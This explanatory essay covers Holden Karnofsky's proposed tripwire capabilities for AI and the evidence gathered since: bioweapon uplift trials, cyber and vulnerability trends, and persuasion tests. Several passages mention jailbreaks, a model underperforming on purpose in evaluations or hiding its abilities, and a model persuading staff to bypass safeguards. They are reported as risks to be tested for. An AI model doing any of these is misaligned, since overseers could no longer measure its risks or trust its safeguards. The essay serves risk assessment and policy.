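# Holden Karnofsky's tripwire capabilities for AI

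## If-then commitments and the place of tripwires in them

A tripwire capability is an ability that could make an AI model a catastrophic risk, and so would oblige its developer to take strong and possibly expensive precautions. Holden Karnofsky, who helped build the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later turned to AI risk, proposed six of them in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in December 2024. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns political and commercial persuasion, and the last is the automation of AI research itself. Karnofsky also gives five criteria for choosing tripwires and pairs the candidates with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. He addresses only where the tripwires should go, and names enforcement,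 transparency and accountability as further problems.

A tripwire is the first half of an if-then commitment, a promise or rule that ties a particular capability to particular risk mitigations. If a model has the capability, the developer must have the mitigations ready, and must delay the model's release or development until they are. Karnofsky (2024) set out the general idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, three months before the December paper, which assumes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists if-then commitments as a key part of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish.

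### How a commitment works

Karnofsky explains if-then commitments through one example, a model that could stand in for a human expert on chemical or biological weapons. The "if" describes what such a model would let somebody do. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. The model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

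The "then" has two parts. Deployment safety means assurance that users cannot get the model to help with things its developer wants it to refuse. Model weight security means preventing anyone from stealing the numbers that make up the trained model and running a copy. Deployment safety does little good without weight security, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. The same reasoning counts against publishing the weights of a model that has crossed this tripwire, though Karnofsky leaves that question open because freely available models also have large benefits.

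Neither deployment safety nor weight security was close to solved in 2024. Users could "jailbreak" models, using certain patterns of dialogue to get around their restrictions. A developer can test deployment safety by hiring a "red team" to attack the model, and can count the safeguard as sufficient only if the team fails. Weight security is harder to certify, because it depends on many separate practices and a weakness in one can undermine the rest. The research organisation RAND had published guidelines on what it takes to keep out different classes of attacker, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both drew on them.

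A developer that cannot provide the two safeguards should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Because even storing the model is banned, a company that finishes training a dangerous model without adequate security has already broken the commitment. In practice, it therefore has to stop further development when the warning signs appear.

Karnofsky allows the "then" to take effect when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present. This buffer is needed because most of the tests that companies can practically run are much easier than the real tasks they are worried about. For example, a model might answer questions about biology without anyone doing laboratory work. A model that does badly on such a test is probably a long way from the tripwire, but one that does well might be dangerous or might only be good at answering test questions.

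Under Anthropic's first policy, which Karnofsky quotes, the company would test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It aimed to set its alarms to go off at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become concerning. A model that narrowly missed setting off the alarm at one test would then have reached only two-thirds of the concerning level by the next. This calculation works if abilities grow fairly smoothly with compute. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that they do. Unforeseen capabilities appear as systems grow, and a model that lacks an ability in testing may show it in a slightly different setting or after further training. The paper concludes that any decision that relies on a model not having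 crossed a line needs a large safety margin.

### The argument for committing in advance

Karnofsky's case starts from the concern that many AI risks have not appeared yet but could appear quickly, because AI no longer has the stable, well-understood limitations it once had (*AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, 2025). This makes waiting for evidence a poor plan. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), published six days after the tripwire paper, he points out that there are no relevant past incidents to study and no frequencies to calculate. Solid answers may not be possible until there are models that clearly pose the risk, and by then the risk may already be significant.

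The precautions take a long time to develop. Nobody could say in 2024 when models would reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing nearly everything else, and strong security takes years of planning and hiring. Karnofsky values commitments partly because they help companies plan. A company that expects the capability in a given number of years can work backwards to the staff it needs now. Anthropic, for example, had reported that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of preparing its next level of safeguards in time. Karnofsky also hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safeguards because they cannot release powerful models without them.

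The advantage of if-then commitments over demanding safeguards at once for every model is that people can support them while disagreeing about when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Those who expect the capabilities soon will expect the commitment to bring important safeguards soon, while those who expect them late or never will expect it to require little more than some testing. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an earlier statement of the idea by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes the same appeal to supporters of a moratorium and to people who think it too early to worry. Bengio and colleagues want governments to use if-then commitments as well, with strict requirements that take effect automatically if AI advances fast and relax if it slows.

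If-then commitments are meant to appeal both to people who think catastrophe is close and to people who doubt it. This is probably the most attractive part of the argument, but it is weaker than it seems. METR makes it conditional on sufficiently accurate evaluations, and in 2023 it worried both about tests that miss the danger and about tests that constantly raise false alarms. People can also disagree about where to set the tripwire, for the same reasons they disagree about timing. Someone who thinks catastrophe is close will want a low threshold with a wide buffer, while someone who doubts it will see that threshold as a burden on harmless products. Karnofsky avoids this problem in his worked example by provisionally assuming that some version of the commitment has benefits greater than its costs.

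In September 2024, Karnofsky sketched a timetable for the last step, from voluntary practice to law. For a year or two, more companies, governments and civil society groups would publish commitments while early adopters learned which tests and safeguards were practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow. Perhaps two years on, at the earliest, policymakers could begin to write regulations based on what had worked.

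Karnofsky knew that the early commitments were vague, and compares them to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software company releases to learn from its users. Nuclear regulators quantify a limited set of ways a reactor core can fail, and drug regulators look at predefined measures of health. AI risk is far broader, and standards for it could take decades to become as mature. He would rather critics ask how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they settle the questions they list as open, than complain about a lack of rigour.

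Governments cannot easily iterate on laws, since every amendment means another political fight. Karnofsky suggests laws that require companies to publish risk practices with certain broad features, such as third-party audits, but leave the details to the companies. He also suggests expert institutes with limited powers, and statutes that guide courts in cases of actual or imminent harm.

The first and last steps of this argument are in tension. If dangerous capabilities may arrive suddenly, regulation that takes several years to develop may come too late. Karnofsky concedes that if AI progress is fast enough, nobody should assume that if-then commitments will be ready to contain the risks.

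### What he concedes, and the escape clause

Karnofsky concedes other limits too. The science was very young, and he describes the work as "experimenting and prototyping", much of which could look ill-conceived after another year or two. Tests can never fully rule out that a model has a tripwire capability, so people who believe the danger is huge and imminent are unlikely to find the framework cautious enough. But it is also hard to know whether a given risk outweighs the technology's benefits. The framework is a poor fit for some harms, especially those that build up through many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better than committing in advance.

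*Taking control* (2023), a critique that calls for much stronger policies against extinction risk, argues that trying to list every danger is a flawed exercise, because people regularly discover what AI systems can do long after millions are using them. Karnofsky accepts the difficulty but thinks perfect foresight is unnecessary, since different threats often call for the same safeguard. Good security for model weights would help against theft by a terrorist group, a hostile state, or someone with a purpose nobody has foreseen. This is a fair answer where the safeguards overlap, but it doesn't address a danger that comes from, say, the ordinary permitted use of a model.

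Karnofsky and his critics partly agree about enforcement. *Taking control* objects that voluntary scaling policies come with no oversight and no penalty for breaking them. Karnofsky agrees that voluntary commitments will probably not keep risks low or stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and says that the law should be stricter than the limits developers would set for themselves. They disagree about whether voluntary commitments are a useful first step. METR sided with Karnofsky, and edited its own post a month after publication to clarify that it did not see such policies as a substitute for regulation.

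The hardest problem for Karnofsky's proposal is that careful developers might keep their commitments and fall behind careless ones. He notes that nearly every way of reducing AI risk has this problem. His answer is an escape clause that lets a developer stop keeping its commitments if a rival with no such commitments is close to building more capable models.

For fuller wording, Karnofsky points to METR, whose version is much more demanding. The developer must have strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models, and must have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It would seek the US government's views on its choices and work with public authorities on immediate limits for all developers, including itself. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe, and accept responsibility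 for continuing.

Under Karnofsky's short wording, a developer could drop its promises merely because it was about to lose its lead, while METR's wording requires it to make an embarrassing public admission first. Either way, the commitment protects least when competition is fiercest, which was one of the complaints in *Taking control*. In 2024 Karnofsky hoped the situation was not imminent, since a small number of developers, all interested in such commitments, seemed likely to build the most capable models of the next generation. When Anthropic rewrote its own policy in 2026, people disputed whether a policy with such a clause had ever amounted to a promise to pause alone.

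### Where the idea came from

The commitments began as "responsible scaling policies", the name METR used when it was still called ARC Evals. Chris Painter of METR writes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that they were first formulated in early 2023, with input from advisers including the AI researcher Paul Christiano. METR published its case for them that September, crediting Christiano with much of the intellectual content and Karnofsky and Painter with help on framing and language. In his acknowledgements, Karnofsky credits the term "if-then commitments" to the paper by Bengio and colleagues, who had urged major AI companies to lay out such commitments promptly, for use until regulation was complete.

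Karnofsky was proposing thresholds for an industry in which his household had a large stake, while helping one company in it apply its own. In April 2024 he left Open Philanthropy to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie. In his announcement, *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he said he wanted less confusion about his part in Open Philanthropy's funding decisions, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company (Anthropic). The disclosure printed with his Carnegie papers gives the marriage and his financial exposure, through his wife, to both Anthropic and OpenAI. By his own later account, he also spent much of his time from about the autumn of 2024 advising Anthropic on how to carry out and improve its policy, and he joined the company full-time in January 2025.

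Three developers had published detailed frameworks by then. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, announced in September 2023, ties rising levels of capability to stricter safeguards and commits the company to pause if its safeguards fall behind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released that December, grades risks from "low" to "critical" and allows the company to deploy only models that score "medium" or below after safeguards are applied. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, lists critical capability levels but lets the company decide case by case which safeguards each level requires.

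At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this sort before a summit in France in early 2025. They agreed to say which risks they would deem intolerable and, in extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The commitments, which Karnofsky reproduces in a note, also call on companies to explain how they chose their thresholds.

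Karnofsky writes that none of the three existing frameworks explained how the company had arrived at its tripwires. He does not blame the companies for this, since they also had to work out tests, safeguards and internal procedures, and getting everything right first might have taken years. But without an explanation, outsiders could not judge whether a threshold was in the right place or argue for a different one. The December paper gives some reasons for its six tripwires that outsiders can dispute, although Karnofsky calls it only a sketch and says that further analysis may undermine the case for any of them.

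## How a tripwire is chosen and tested

Karnofsky sets five criteria for a good tripwire, and offers his six candidates as abilities that at least plausibly meet all of them.

1. The capability connects to a plausible threat model, an account of who could use it, or how the model itself could act, to cause a given harm. If a developer released such a model widely without special precautions, it would add to the risks society already faces. This excludes abilities that are merely impressive, and help that anyone can already get from a textbook.
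2. Keeping the risk low could take mitigations that are hard to put in place. Karnofsky's examples are deployment safety, model weight security, and a sound plan for preventing or detecting an AI that seeks power against its developer's wishes. Where a quick, cheap fix exists, the developer should simply apply it as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible.
3. Without those mitigations, the potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, and/or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
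4. The description of the capability can guide the design of a limit eval. This counts against phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance", from OpenAI's framework, which two teams could turn into tests of very different difficulty.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon. Karnofsky mostly considers things that some human experts can already do, and asks what would follow if a developer could copy such an expert and run it at scale. He assumes an AI that works through a computer, as a remote employee would, so he leaves out anything that needs a physical presence. He also drops some abilities for which another tripwire would give early warning.

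### The damage criterion

The requirement of very high damage rules out many candidates, because the damage has to stay high even after society has responded. Karnofsky gives fraud as an example of a harm that may fail this test. A model might be extremely useful for large-scale scams, but the early scams would probably push banks to invest more in detection, including with the same kind of AI, and that could shrink the opportunity before the losses became very large. This reasoning suits fraud because the harm comes in many small pieces and the banks have money at stake. It would not apply to a harm that was catastrophic the first time it happened.

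The dollar figures are based on a cost-benefit rule. In principle, the mitigations should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying or restricting the model's beneficial uses. Karnofsky calls this a high bar.

This example applies the rule to invented numbers. Suppose a capability brings a 2 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, and safeguards would cut that to 0.5 percent. The expected saving is 1.5 percent of $100 billion, or $1.5 billion a year. Now suppose the chance is only 0.2 percent, and the same safeguards cut it to 0.05 percent. The expected saving falls to $150 million a year. If the safeguards cost $500 million a year, they are well worth the money in the first case, but in the second they cost more than three times what they save. The disaster is the same size in both cases and the safeguards remove three-quarters of the risk in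 both, so the difference comes entirely from the initial probability, which somebody has to guess.

To guess at suitable tripwires, Karnofsky gathered possible threats from conversations with company teams, the American and British AI safety institutes and subject experts. He and collaborators from other organisations then made rough estimates of the damage each credible threat could do, with and without strict mitigations, and revised the list through several drafts. He calls the process "not near sufficient". No tripwire's threat modelling had reached the stage of an in-depth public report, and he gives only brief reasons for thinking very high damages plausible, without answering the counterarguments. He expects judgement calls about likelihood and acceptable risk to play a large part however good the research becomes.

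### The novice weapons tripwire

The first candidate tripwire, from Karnofsky's companion paper, is an AI weapons adviser that would give a novice with about $50,000 and six months a better than 10 percent chance of making a weapon. The weapon need not be new, because the concern is that many more people could make weapons that experts already know how to make.

Few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and hardly any of them want to. An AI model that could stand in for an expert would make that expertise available to everyone with access to the model, including the few people who do want to make such a weapon. Terrorists have tried before; the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo spent heavily on difficult chemical and biological projects that ultimately failed. In 2024, experts disagreed about whether someone with ordinary skills and a modest budget could make a biological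 weapon at all, and researchers were still testing whether remote advice could make up for a novice's lack of laboratory experience.

The tripwire easily meets the criterion that mitigations be difficult, since neither reliable refusals nor strong weight security existed. To show the potential damage, Karnofsky cites COVID-19, which cost the world economy trillions of dollars. This comparison illustrates how bad a pandemic can be, but it is not evidence of how likely a deliberate one is. Unlike with fraud, a first successful attack could do enormous harm before anyone had adapted. Society can prepare beforehand, for example by restricting access to key materials, and Karnofsky accepts that good enough restrictions might contain the risk whatever AI can do.

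Researchers have since published estimates of the missing probability. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. Luca Righetti had commented in depth on both of Karnofsky's papers, so this is the same line of thought carried further more than an independent check on it. The model combines six quantities:

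- how many people there are with a given level of training
- what share of them could do the laboratory work
- what share would be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
- how many people an epidemic would kill

Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and helps with planning an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. This average includes years without an epidemic, so on the central estimate the harm far exceeds Karnofsky's threshold for a tripwire.

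But this estimate is very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly chance with AI help runs from 0.15 to 13 percent. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and gave a somewhat lower central figure of 0.6 percent, also with wide ranges.

A larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent a year. It rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Assuming such an epidemic would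 cost $1 trillion, those measures would be worth $8.5 billion a year. However, some of that benefit comes from screening by DNA sellers, which an AI developer's commitment can't secure.

The best models of 2024 probably lacked the capability, but human experts have it and could partly convey it through text and pictures. Most people in the Forecasting Research Institute survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of a related skill, troubleshooting experiments, until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025.

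### Limit evals

The remaining criterion is that the tripwire can guide a limit eval. Karnofsky starts from an ideal experiment in which determined, reasonably talented novices try to make and release a particular weapon. One group has the AI model, basic equipment and public sources, and a control group has everything except the model. The experiment would test whether the group with the model succeeds reasonably often, and more often than the control group. Nobody could run it, most obviously because it would produce weapons. A limit eval is the closest practical approximation, with novices attempting laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work but use a harmless substitute.

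Even the limit eval is slow and expensive, so companies mostly use easier tests. A model that can coach a novice through the whole job must be able to answer basic questions about it, so a model that fails those questions would also fail the limit eval and very likely lacks the tripwire capability. Evaluators can use any cheap test if they can argue that a model must be able to pass it to pass the limit eval.

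Passing the limit eval doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since success in a controlled setting may not carry over to the real world. But no harder test is practical at that point, so Karnofsky concludes that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the capability is present and adopt burdensome mitigations if necessary. This in effect reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it added safeguards to a model because it could no longer rule out the danger.

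The weak point in testing is inferring that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can show what a model is able to do but can never establish the upper limit of its abilities. On one benchmark for a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might underperform on purpose.

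Karnofsky says testers should make a serious effort at elicitation, which means giving skilled people the time and resources to get the best performance they can. He also says developers should keep the buffer that his if-then commitments allow for. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that buffers are reliable, because a buffer depends on a milder warning ability appearing well before the dangerous one, and the two might appear close together or at the same time.

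Karnofsky's answer is fairly strong for the novice weapons tripwire. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, and that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs. Evaluators can work with versions of the model that have no safety training, an advantage that lasts only as long as nobody steals or publishes the weights. Karnofsky's answer is much less convincing for a hostile state with its own experts, or for a model that hides what it can do. Even amateurs pose a difficulty, because they may be able to use a better technique that somebody else publishes after the model's release.

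### The 2025 laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran something close to the limit eval Karnofsky had described, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

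Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters, or with AI raising it more than two and a half times, which would take the internet group's 6.6 percent to about 17 percent.

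Other measures favoured the AI group. It succeeded more often at growing cells, one of the core tasks (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), though the difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group did better at 21 of them. Their analysis of all five tasks pooled together, devised after seeing the results, suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range is 0.74 to 2.62, so no effect is still possible.

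So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. With the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result surprised specialists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from 77 forecasters and experts. Their median prediction was a 27 percent success rate for the AI group, and the virologists expected 40 percent. After learning the outcome, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said a future trial in which AI raised success from 5 to 25 percent would increase that estimate to 0.7 percent. So even a clear result from a limit eval would change the probability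 in the cost-benefit rule by only a factor of two or three.

The trial was easier than the scenario in Karnofsky's tripwire in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and worked on separate tasks that they never had to combine into one process. It was harder in other ways, because they had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, where Karnofsky imagines six months, and could not study the tasks at home. They were also paid volunteers, who may have been less determined than someone planning an attack. It is hard to say which differences matter more, so both groups finishing below Karnofsky's 10 percent is weak evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of the tripwire.

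The trial gives good evidence that written tests overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it. The two findings fit Karnofsky's distinction between easier tests and limit evals. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices were not using them as well as they could have. The same may have been true in the laboratory trial, where 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. Yet the participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than the rest.

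Whether the trial's result applies to later models depends on why AI failed to help. Better models could change the result a lot if the advice was wrong, but might change little if the obstacle was manual skill, which comes only with practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found many errors in the advice. In one core task, participants had to choose the right components and method before doing any bench work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right components, but only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded, which suggests that the manual work was less of an obstacle than it first seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes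 and handle badly written questions better. They expect that later trials could find a larger effect, though only another trial with novices would show how large.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. A null result goes out of date as models improve, but a positive one would have remained informative because later models would probably be at least as helpful.

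This is difficult for limit evals because they are slow. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, reports in a piece for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether results from the quicker tests used for each release still indicate what developers think they do. A company could then tighten its safeguards if a trial's results were worrying. This only works if the company still controls the model, since it cannot recall one whose weights it has published.

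## Tripwires for state weapons programmes, cyberattack, persuasion and AI research

Karnofsky suggests a number for the novice weapons tripwire, a better than 10 percent chance of success. His other five candidates are less precise. For state weapons programmes and cyber operations, he compares what a government could do with an AI model's help to what the best human teams can do. For software vulnerabilities, persuasion and AI research, he defines the threshold with the words "dramatically" or "dramatic". His notes give illustrative figures for such terms, which a company or government could adjust to its own tolerance for risk.

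| Tripwire | What AI would have to make possible | How Karnofsky rates the damage argument |
|---|---|---|
| State weapons programmes | Several moderately resourced states can develop, produce and deploy chemical or biological weapons at least as well as a well-resourced team of top experts could in 2023 | Possibly much worse than a natural pandemic, which can cost trillions of dollars |
| Cyber operations | A moderately resourced state matches the top intelligence services at remote attacks | Hard to estimate, and probably weaker than for some other tripwires |
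| Software vulnerabilities | Dramatically faster discovery of new, high-value flaws and ways to exploit them | Plausibly tens of billions of dollars a year, but again probably weaker |
| Persuasion | Professional persuaders change dramatically more views or actions per dollar | Hard to quantify, but at least plausibly large enough |
| AI research | AI does all the work of a top company's research teams at similar cost, or progress becomes dramatically faster than in 2022–2024 | Speculative and highly debatable, with stakes that some people put as high as extinction |

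### State weapons programmes

A government that wants to develop an advanced weapon in secret needs excellent scientists, and recruiting them is difficult and risky. Karnofsky worries that an AI model could take their place, either by doing the experts' work or by contributing to new scientific tools. More countries could then build such weapons without anyone noticing, which would raise the chances of a war or an accidental release. Comparing the model with the best team of 2023 is useful because it keeps the standard fixed as experts start to use AI too.

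The mitigations are again deployment safety and model weight security, but both would have to withstand a state's attempts to jailbreak or steal the model. For the limit eval, evaluators would recruit people with some expertise, like the staff of a second-tier weapons programme, and see whether the model lets them do harmless proxy tasks that normally require a top expert. Evaluators could also have human experts coach less experienced people through a messaging platform, to find out how much that kind of advice can help.

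Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, challenged physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon with basic support and no access to classified information. The experiment is a good model for the design part of the tripwire, but a weaker one for production and deployment, where a team can fail even with a sound design.

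The closest thing to a current measurement is Anthropic's assessment of its own models against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, puts it above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". The company reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

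A model that cannot replace rare experts probably cannot raise a state programme to their level, so these judgements suggest that current models fall short of the tripwire. But they are a developer's assessments of its own products. The standard has also changed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy.

### Cyber operations

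The first cyber tripwire covers only what attackers can do remotely, so it excludes recruiting insiders and anything else that requires someone to be near the target. Karnofsky is most concerned about attacks that disable critical infrastructure, such as power and water plants, at scale, and about theft of AI model weights. A state that stole one generation of a model might find it easier to steal the next.

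Karnofsky's argument about damage relies on the theft of records by hackers from the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency. The theft arguably did the most harm by damaging American covert operations in China. Nobody knows how to put a dollar figure on that harm, or how to predict what would happen if such breaches became easier. He still thinks heavy spending on mitigations is at least plausibly justified. He also calls the capability threshold high, and notes that models well below it might already pose significant risks.

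For the limit eval, cyber specialists typical of a moderately resourced state programme would use the model to attempt attacks as difficult as those the top services have carried out. They would target only organisations that had agreed to take part, take no sensitive information, and explain afterwards how they got in. But the top services keep their best work secret, so evaluators outside government would have to guess how difficult the attacks should be.

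The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the trend on much smaller tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that by late 2025 models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete without help. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

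These tasks test specific skills, but a state's cyber operation combines many skills over a long campaign. The measurements therefore show that models are approaching the tripwire quickly, but not how far they still are from it.

A second AISI measurement, of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, matters more for the mitigations. The best open-weight model AISI had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was about as capable at cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a moderately resourced state doesn't need to steal one or find a jailbreak. If the gap holds, excellent security at the leading companies would delay such a state by months, which helps mainly if defenders can use the time.

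### Software vulnerabilities

Karnofsky gives vulnerability discovery its own tripwire because a model might become extremely good at it while remaining poor at the rest of a cyber operation. He doubts that the ability is a major risk by itself, because software developers could use it to find and fix flaws first, and an attacker needs much more than a flaw and an exploit (a working method of using the flaw). The danger would come if attackers had an extremely large supply of the most valuable exploits, such as those that work without the victim clicking on anything, because defenders might be unable to repair software fast enough. A state with stolen model weights could also build up a private stock of exploits.

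His main example is NotPetya, a 2017 attack that relied largely on two exploits and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. That is about the size of the smaller catastrophe in his damage criterion, and several such attacks a year would cause tens of billions of dollars of damage annually. But he also notes that many years pass without an attack on this scale, and that damages seem to have been falling over time. His argument therefore depends on AI reversing this decline, at least until defenders catch up.

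Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether it gets better at finding software flaws or at exploiting them. Finding a flaw can help both sides, because the developer can repair it. A working exploit mostly helps attackers, who can use it even after a repair is released, against anyone slow to install it. In early 2026, Anthropic described its Opus 4.6 model as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, with a success rate near zero at developing exploits without human help. A month later, the company reported that engineers with no formal security training had set Mythos Preview to work overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

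Karnofsky suggests intensively assessing how much a model would help cyberattackers and defenders before its developer releases it widely or builds a more powerful version. Anthropic's later releases show one way to act on such an assessment. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but filters block some riskier tasks. Anthropic accepts that they also block some harmless work. Only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards.

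In the proposed limit eval, evaluators would give vulnerability researchers early access to a model and guidance on using it, then see whether they find and exploit flaws at a much higher rate. But a "dramatic" increase could mean different things for experts and beginners. An expert who goes from ten valuable discoveries a year to thirty has tripled their rate, while a beginner who goes from none to one has no earlier rate to multiply. The test doesn't cover beginners, such as those involved in the overnight exploits at Anthropic. Even so, a change from almost no success to working exploits within about a month is dramatic in any ordinary sense, and models have probably already crossed this tripwire or are about to.

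### Persuasion

Karnofsky measures persuasion by effect per dollar, for example how many voters a given budget can get to switch candidates. An AI model might improve on advertising by talking with each voter, learning about them and choosing the anecdotes and arguments most likely to persuade them.

Karnofsky fears that highly persuasive models could tilt elections in many democracies. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibited the use of their models for political persuasion, but such a ban would mostly restrain people who follow rules, giving an advantage to those willing to break them or steal the weights. He also thinks the ability could be an early sign of something more extreme, such as a model that persuades a company's employees to bypass its safeguards.

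Because of the first of these harms, wide access may be a better remedy than restriction. If every campaign can use the same tool, rule-breakers lose their advantage. But Karnofsky also sees a drawback, because a tool that turns money or computing power into votes more efficiently would give more political power to whoever has the most of either. Wide access also wouldn't stop a model from manipulating its developer's staff, which might need the strictest precautions.

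It is hard to write an if-then commitment when the right response could be either to lock a model down or to open it up. Crossing the persuasion tripwire would therefore lead first to a closer review of how large the effect is, whether the model persuades with true information or false claims, and whether it systematically favours some views. The review is sensible, but a company cannot spend years preparing a safeguard if it won't know which one it needs until the review is done.

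The limit eval is the most concrete part of the proposal. A professional persuader would design the best AI strategy they could, and researchers would randomly assign volunteers to receive either that strategy or a traditional method. The researchers would then compare the two groups' views or voting plans, and compare the cost per changed vote with existing estimates for television advertisements and canvassing. Josh Kalla, a political scientist who studies campaigns, commented on this part of the paper.

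Volunteers make such an experiment cheap, but they can also make AI look more persuasive than it is, because they have already agreed to give it their attention. Suppose an advertisement costs 50 cents per viewer and changes one vote in 400, so each changed vote costs $200. A conversation with a model changes one vote in 50 and costs almost nothing to run, but if a campaign has to spend $4 to get each voter to start the conversation, each changed vote still costs about $200. In this invented example, the cost of getting voters' attention cancels out an eightfold gain in persuasiveness. A fair test would have to include the cost of reaching people who did not volunteer.

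### AI research

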